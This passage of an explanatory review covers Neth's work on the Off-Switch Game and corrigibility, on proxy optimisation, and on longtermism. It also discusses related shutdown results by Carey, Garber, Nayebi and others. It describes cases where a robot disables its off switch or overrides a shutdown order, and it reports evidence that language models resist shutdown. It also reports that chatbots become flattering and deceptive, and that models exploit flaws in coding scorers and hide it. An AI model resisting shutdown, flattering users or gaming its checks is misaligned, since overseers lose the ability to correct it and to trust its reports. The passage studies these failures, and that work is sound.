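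Neth also grants that Rob might still defer most of the time, and that the broader idea of teaching AI systems what people want as they go along, instead of giving them a fixed objective, may be sound even if this theorem is not enough to support it. The discussion also assumes that it makes sense to model AI systems as following decision rules. Neth concedes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. If present systems do not maximise expected utility, the theorem gives no assurance about them, and Neth's examples do not predict what they will do.

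### Other results on shutdown

Other researchers have found more ways the guarantee can fail. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that if the human is not the only source of information, the robot may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accordingly treats deference as depending on both the robot's sources of information and how well calibrated its uncertainty is.

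Errors in the robot's own model can do more damage. Milli and colleagues proved in 2017 that a robot with the right credences about what a human wants does not lose value on average by departing from the human's orders. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) describes this theorem and shows what can happen when a programming mistake makes those credences wrong.

In Neth's example, there is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function has its sign reversed. In half of those cases, the robot scores an action at 54 when its value to the human is −50. The robot uses a shutdown order only as evidence about which of two preferences the human has, and its faulty function favours going ahead under both, so it goes ahead despite the order. These cases lower the game's expected value by 2.5, and since the human can never gain more than 2, no strategy makes the game worth playing.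 If the robot is forced to obey the order, the game becomes worth playing, because one simple strategy gives the human an average payoff of 0.9. However, the problem returns if the robot can avoid situations in which the shutdown button works.

Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should obey for a trial period, check how well its model predicts the human's orders, and keep obeying if the model does badly. Carey objects that this check relies on the robot's beliefs about the world, which may also be wrong. He would prefer shutdown to depend on one small component that engineers can verify.

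In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) keep both sides rational and change only what each side knows. In their main example, an AI has written code to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs the old or new version of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, while new code is worth −5 on the old system and 5 on the new one.

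If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to approve only on the new system, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI therefore does better by sometimes not asking, even though the human is rational and honest. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less often. But always deferring is an optimal policy if the human knows everything relevant that the AI does.

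In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) instead makes deference a goal in its own right. His robot scores +1 for waiting for the human and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off. Separate scores cover keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Nayebi gives deference so much weight that no combination of the other scores can outweigh it, which is possible because the task reward has an upper limit. The robot therefore waits however unreliable the human is.

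This avoids Neth's objection about misleading signals, but the robot would also wait for the toddler's answer. Nayebi proves that a system can accept correction and still do harm on average. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume an overseer who always stops the robot when its action looks worse than shutdown. If the robot learns these priorities imperfectly, his limit on the probability of failure rises in proportion to the error. His result may be closer to the middle ground that Neth hopes for, though it guarantees deference by requiring it from the start instead of deriving it from uncertainty.

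Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also give shutdown priority over everything else. Their robot compares options first by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. A fixed bonus for complying would not be enough, because the value of finishing enough tasks could exceed it. They leave open how to build this priority into a real system.

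Benavoli and colleagues also propose letting people report that they cannot compare two options. Someone forced to choose between such options may choose differently each time, and so look unreliable to a robot even if they are perfectly rational.

They also respond to several of Neth's objections, including that conditionalization is difficult. In 1,000 simulated games, robots that only approximated conditionalization made similar decisions to one another and often deferred, while a robot that ignored its uncertainty never deferred. Approximation may therefore work well in practice, but this does not restore the guarantee. They say that whether a robot should defer to an error-prone human depends on the case, and that how an AI system should keep updating its beliefs remains an open problem.

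## When maximising a simplified measure of value does harm

An AI designer who cannot write down everything people want may settle for a simpler goal that a computer can measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when this does harm. Institutions face the same question. Schools try to raise test scores because education is hard to measure, and governments pursue economic growth in place of welfare.

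The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that such metrics distort people's values, and calls this "value capture". Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases, but thinks this does not settle whether using a metric is a mistake. A *proxy utility* is a simplified measure that someone maximises in place of what they really value. It leaves things out by definition, but it also makes a decision possible when the full value is too complicated to measure. This practical case for using a proxy no longer holds if maximising it eventually lowers true value, which Neth calls *proxy failure*.

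### A model with limited resources

To find out when this happens, Neth uses a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) built in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* to study incomplete goals in AI. The model describes the state of the world as a list of n numbers, each giving the level of one feature that matters, such as people's health. No feature can fall below a fixed minimum. True utility depends on all n features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Raising any feature makes the world better if the others stay the same, but it uses up limited resources. An optimiser, which could be an AI system or a government, keeps moving to states its resources allow until the proxy is as high as it can go.

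Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The best the site could do is 5 of each, for a total of 20. But the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. If the lowest level of each feature is 0, maximising their sum gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

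If the optimiser settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy omits will be at its minimum of zero. Suppose the optimiser stopped while community well-being was still above its minimum. Lowering well-being slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources, which the optimiser could spend on advertising revenue to raise the proxy. The proxy would therefore not yet have reached its highest value. The same argument applies to every other omitted feature.

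This also explains how a correlation can stop holding. Someone who cares only about x may maximise y because the two usually rise together. Since y omits x, the optimiser will sacrifice x for more y once the two compete for resources.

The proof assumes that every feature always competes with the others in this way, but in practice features often contribute to one another. A site with a miserable community may lose its users and then its revenue, so even an optimiser that maximises only revenue might keep the community fairly happy. The theorem fits best where the unmeasured features contribute little to the measured ones.

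A proxy can also drive a feature to its minimum without doing harm. Suppose someone values x + 2y and can choose any amounts of x and y that add up to at most 5. Their best choice is to put everything into y and leave x at zero. Maximising the proxy y leads to the same choice, so a proxy does harm only if some further condition holds.

### When the proxy makes things worse

Neth's main example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can fall below 0, and resources allow only states where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature takes twice the resources of the one before. The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a true utility of 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads to about (4.25, 0), with a true utility of 4.25.

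One possible route there from (3, 3) is:

| Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, happiness rises without any loss of beauty, because (3, 3) leaves some resources unused. After that, each gain in happiness requires a larger loss of beauty, and gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness means losing two units of beauty.

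Starting from (2, 2), the same proxy does some good. True utility begins at 4 and ends at 4.25.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition for harm that Neth calls *Compactness*. It concerns the set of states that resources allow, ignoring the minimum levels, and that have at least a given true utility. Whatever that given level is, the set must include its own boundary and not stretch to infinity. Roughly, nobody can keep giving up one feature for another forever without true utility dropping below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the condition holds exactly when maximising any proxy would push true utility below any chosen level, provided that a feature the proxy omits can fall far enough.

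Neth finds this too weak, because the feature may not be able to fall that far. The happiness example satisfies Compactness, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off, because beauty cannot fall below 0.

The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every true utility function that has a lowest possible value. Neth shows this by rescaling x + y to lie always between 0 and 1, without changing the ranking of states. Every state now has a utility above 0, so the set of states with utility of at least 0 stretches to infinity and Compactness fails. Maximising the proxy still leads to the same corner, which is still worse than (3, 3).

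Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every affordable state with the highest true utility, at least one feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum now, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Under Minimal Balance, maximising the proxy never leads to the best state. Under Actual Balance, it eventually leads to a state worse than the starting point. The happiness example satisfies Minimal Balance because the best state includes some beauty. It also satisfies Actual Balance if the starting point is (3, 3), because true utility there is 6 and no state without beauty exceeds 4.25. It doesn't satisfy Actual Balance if the starting point is (2, 2).

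Both conditions require less of the true utility function than Compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, so people who doubt that anyone can put exact numbers on value can accept both conditions.

To support Actual Balance, Neth describes a university department that counts publications. More papers might make up for slightly less significant ones, but no number of trivial papers would make the department's research better than it is now. Neth suggests that the world is generally somewhat well-rounded in this way, and that there is some reason for how things are.

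That is more plausible for a good department than for a bad one. Actual Balance is most likely to hold where there is already a lot to lose, so a crude measure is safest where things are going badly. The condition also comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem leaves open only whether losing the omitted features would make the world worse than it is now, which people have to judge case by case.

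Maximising a proxy can do harm even when Actual Balance fails. Suppose the recommendation site starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of variety and well-being, for a total of 16. Actual Balance fails because the site could lose either variety or well-being entirely and still reach 17.3 by spreading its resources over the other three features. Maximising the proxy still lowers the total to about 14.1, because it eliminates both variety and well-being.

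All these results concern where optimisation ends. How soon it does harm depends on the route. On the route in the table, true utility falls below its starting level only after happiness passes 4, when the optimiser has made four-fifths of the possible gain in the proxy. Neth accepts that the results cover only the long run, but thinks it would be foolish to hope that everyone will be dead before proxies fail. The basic model leaves out uncertainty, but Neth shows that the results still hold if each number represents a feature's expected level.

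### A dilemma for decision theory

According to decision theory, people should maximise a utility function, but Neth argues that they often have no suitable one. A function that captured everything they value would be too complicated to write down, and maximising one simple enough to write down, such as money, can lead to proxy failure. Looking for a better measure also has drawbacks. In the happiness example, maximising the proxy leads to a state with 2.4 less utility than the best one, so finding and maximising true utility is better only if doing so lowers utility by less than 2.4.

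One reply is that nobody needs to write the function down. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain consistency axioms chooses as if they were maximising some utility function. So people could just keep their preferences consistent.

Neth objects that this gives very little guidance, since an AI system could satisfy every axiom and still kill everyone. Having the system learn people's preferences is no easier than constructing a proxy, because learning all of someone's preferences amounts to learning their utility function. The objection is strongest when designers choose a goal for a machine, because a person who follows their own preferences at least starts from something they care about.

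Another option is to keep changing the proxy, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed can work in their model. At each stage, someone calculates how much true utility a small amount of resources would add through each feature. At (4, 2) in the happiness example, the same resources add four times as much through beauty as through happiness. The next proxy covers only the features where resources do the most and the least good, while the others stay fixed. The optimiser then moves resources from their least valuable use to their most valuable. Given Compactness, repeating this leads to the best state.

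As Neth points out, this requires someone to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. They would also have to hold constant some features that they may be unable to measure. Some machine learning researchers use several proxies at once, which can help, but not with a feature that every proxy omits.

Neth is more hopeful about "chill optimization", which means maximising the best available proxy, stopping when things start to get worse, and then looking for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling. On the route in the table, a chill optimizer would stop at about (3.58, 3), with a true utility of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64.

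Stopping at the right time is harder in real cases. The harm may come after a delay, or a natural disaster may be making things worse while maximising the proxy is helping. Laws or institutional rules may require people to continue. An overseer who judged progress by the proxy would never see a reason to stop.

With AI, this remedy also works only if the system lets people switch it off, which the Off-Switch Game does not guarantee. Neth mentions some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Neth still calls reliable shutdown "arguably more tractable" than finding the best proxy for every state. That seems right, since Nayebi's robot, for example, waits for a human without knowing anything about what the human values. Even with reliable shutdown, somebody has to notice when to switch the system off.

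### AI training, benchmarks and charity

Neth expects proxy failure to matter especially for AI, because training strongly optimises a chosen measure and a single system may affect people all over the world. Of the experiments Neth cites, the one by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) matches the model most closely. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, with rewards from a simplified model of what people prefer. As the score from this preference model increased, the quality it was supposed to measure first rose and then fell, as true utility does in the table.

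Neth's other examples fit the model less neatly. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and Neth cites Pan and colleagues (2024) and Williams and colleagues (2025) for the claim that chatbots become flattering and deceptive because users like it. In the model, harm comes from moving resources away from whatever the proxy omits, but flattery earns high ratings directly, so it need not free up any resources.

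Neth also cites Chen and colleagues (2025) for evidence that language models exploit flaws in the scoring of coding problems and hide that they have done so. The theoretical model fits this case better, since a shortcut saves the effort of solving the problem. Both cases are proxy failures in the broad sense that the measure rises while true value falls, but they do not show that training drives every unmeasured feature to its minimum.

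Neth also defends sceptics accused of moving the goalposts when an AI system passes a test of intelligence. Any such test is a proxy, and a system that passes it may reveal what the test left out. Neth's example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Revising a test is reasonable if the sceptics can name what the old one missed. Without that condition, they could use the same argument to dismiss any success.

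In ethics and public policy, Neth argues that choosing actions by maximising a measure of their consequences is often self-defeating in the long run. His targets include policies that aim only at GDP, cost-benefit analysis (which adds up a policy's gains and losses), and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources).

The argument is strongest against people who pursue one fixed measure without limit. A charity that uses the cost of saving a life to choose between a few health programmes is far from the end of the process in the theorem. The charity may also operate where people are so badly off that Actual Balance does not hold. Neth allows that using a proxy might be fine for those who do not optimise too hard.

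### Near-term consequences and the far future

Measurement is especially hard when the consequences lie centuries away. "Longtermist Myopia" (2025), which PhilPeople lists as joint work by Neth and the philosopher Amanda Askell, gives several reasons to decide by near-term consequences even if the future matters just as much as the present. An action's effects tend to fade over time, and fewer of them are predictable. The other reasons concern uncertainty about morality and existential risk, which is the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy humanity or its long-term potential.

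Askell and Neth hold that both optimism and pessimism about existential risk favour attention to the near term. A pessimist might put the chance of humanity's destruction at 10% every century. Humanity would then have a 35% chance of surviving ten centuries and only a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty, so consequences in the distant future would add little to an action's expected utility. Optimism could have a similar effect, because there is little to gain by reducing a risk that is already tiny.

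Neither line of thought is a reason to ignore a catastrophe that could happen soon, since the catastrophe would be a near-term consequence. In the forum post *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, one reader of the chapter argues that people can make existential risk a top priority simply because it threatens them and their families.

The same reader summarises the argument from moral uncertainty. There are many plausible arguments for giving later benefits less weight, and fewer for giving them equal or greater weight, so someone who is unsure should discount the future slightly. Even a 1% annual discount makes a benefit 500 years away count for less than a hundredth of the same benefit today.

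The reader accepts something like this for humanity as a whole, but replies that most people and institutions already discount the future, so individual longtermists should give the future full weight to correct the balance. The reader finds the difficulty of prediction the most convincing reason. The reader is less persuaded that effects fade, because some present actions, such as steering the development of very powerful AI, might have lasting consequences.

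Deciding by near-term consequences also uses a proxy, because it leaves out the far future. If near-term and long-term goods compete for resources, the theorem in the proxy paper implies that maximising the near-term goods would eventually drive the long-term ones to their minimum. Neth notes in that paper that a lack of control can prevent proxy failure. If the effects of present actions mostly fade, nobody has enough control over the far future to drive long-term goods to their minimum. The danger is greatest when the effects don't fade, such as when using up an irreplaceable resource brings a near-term gain but a predictable and permanent loss.
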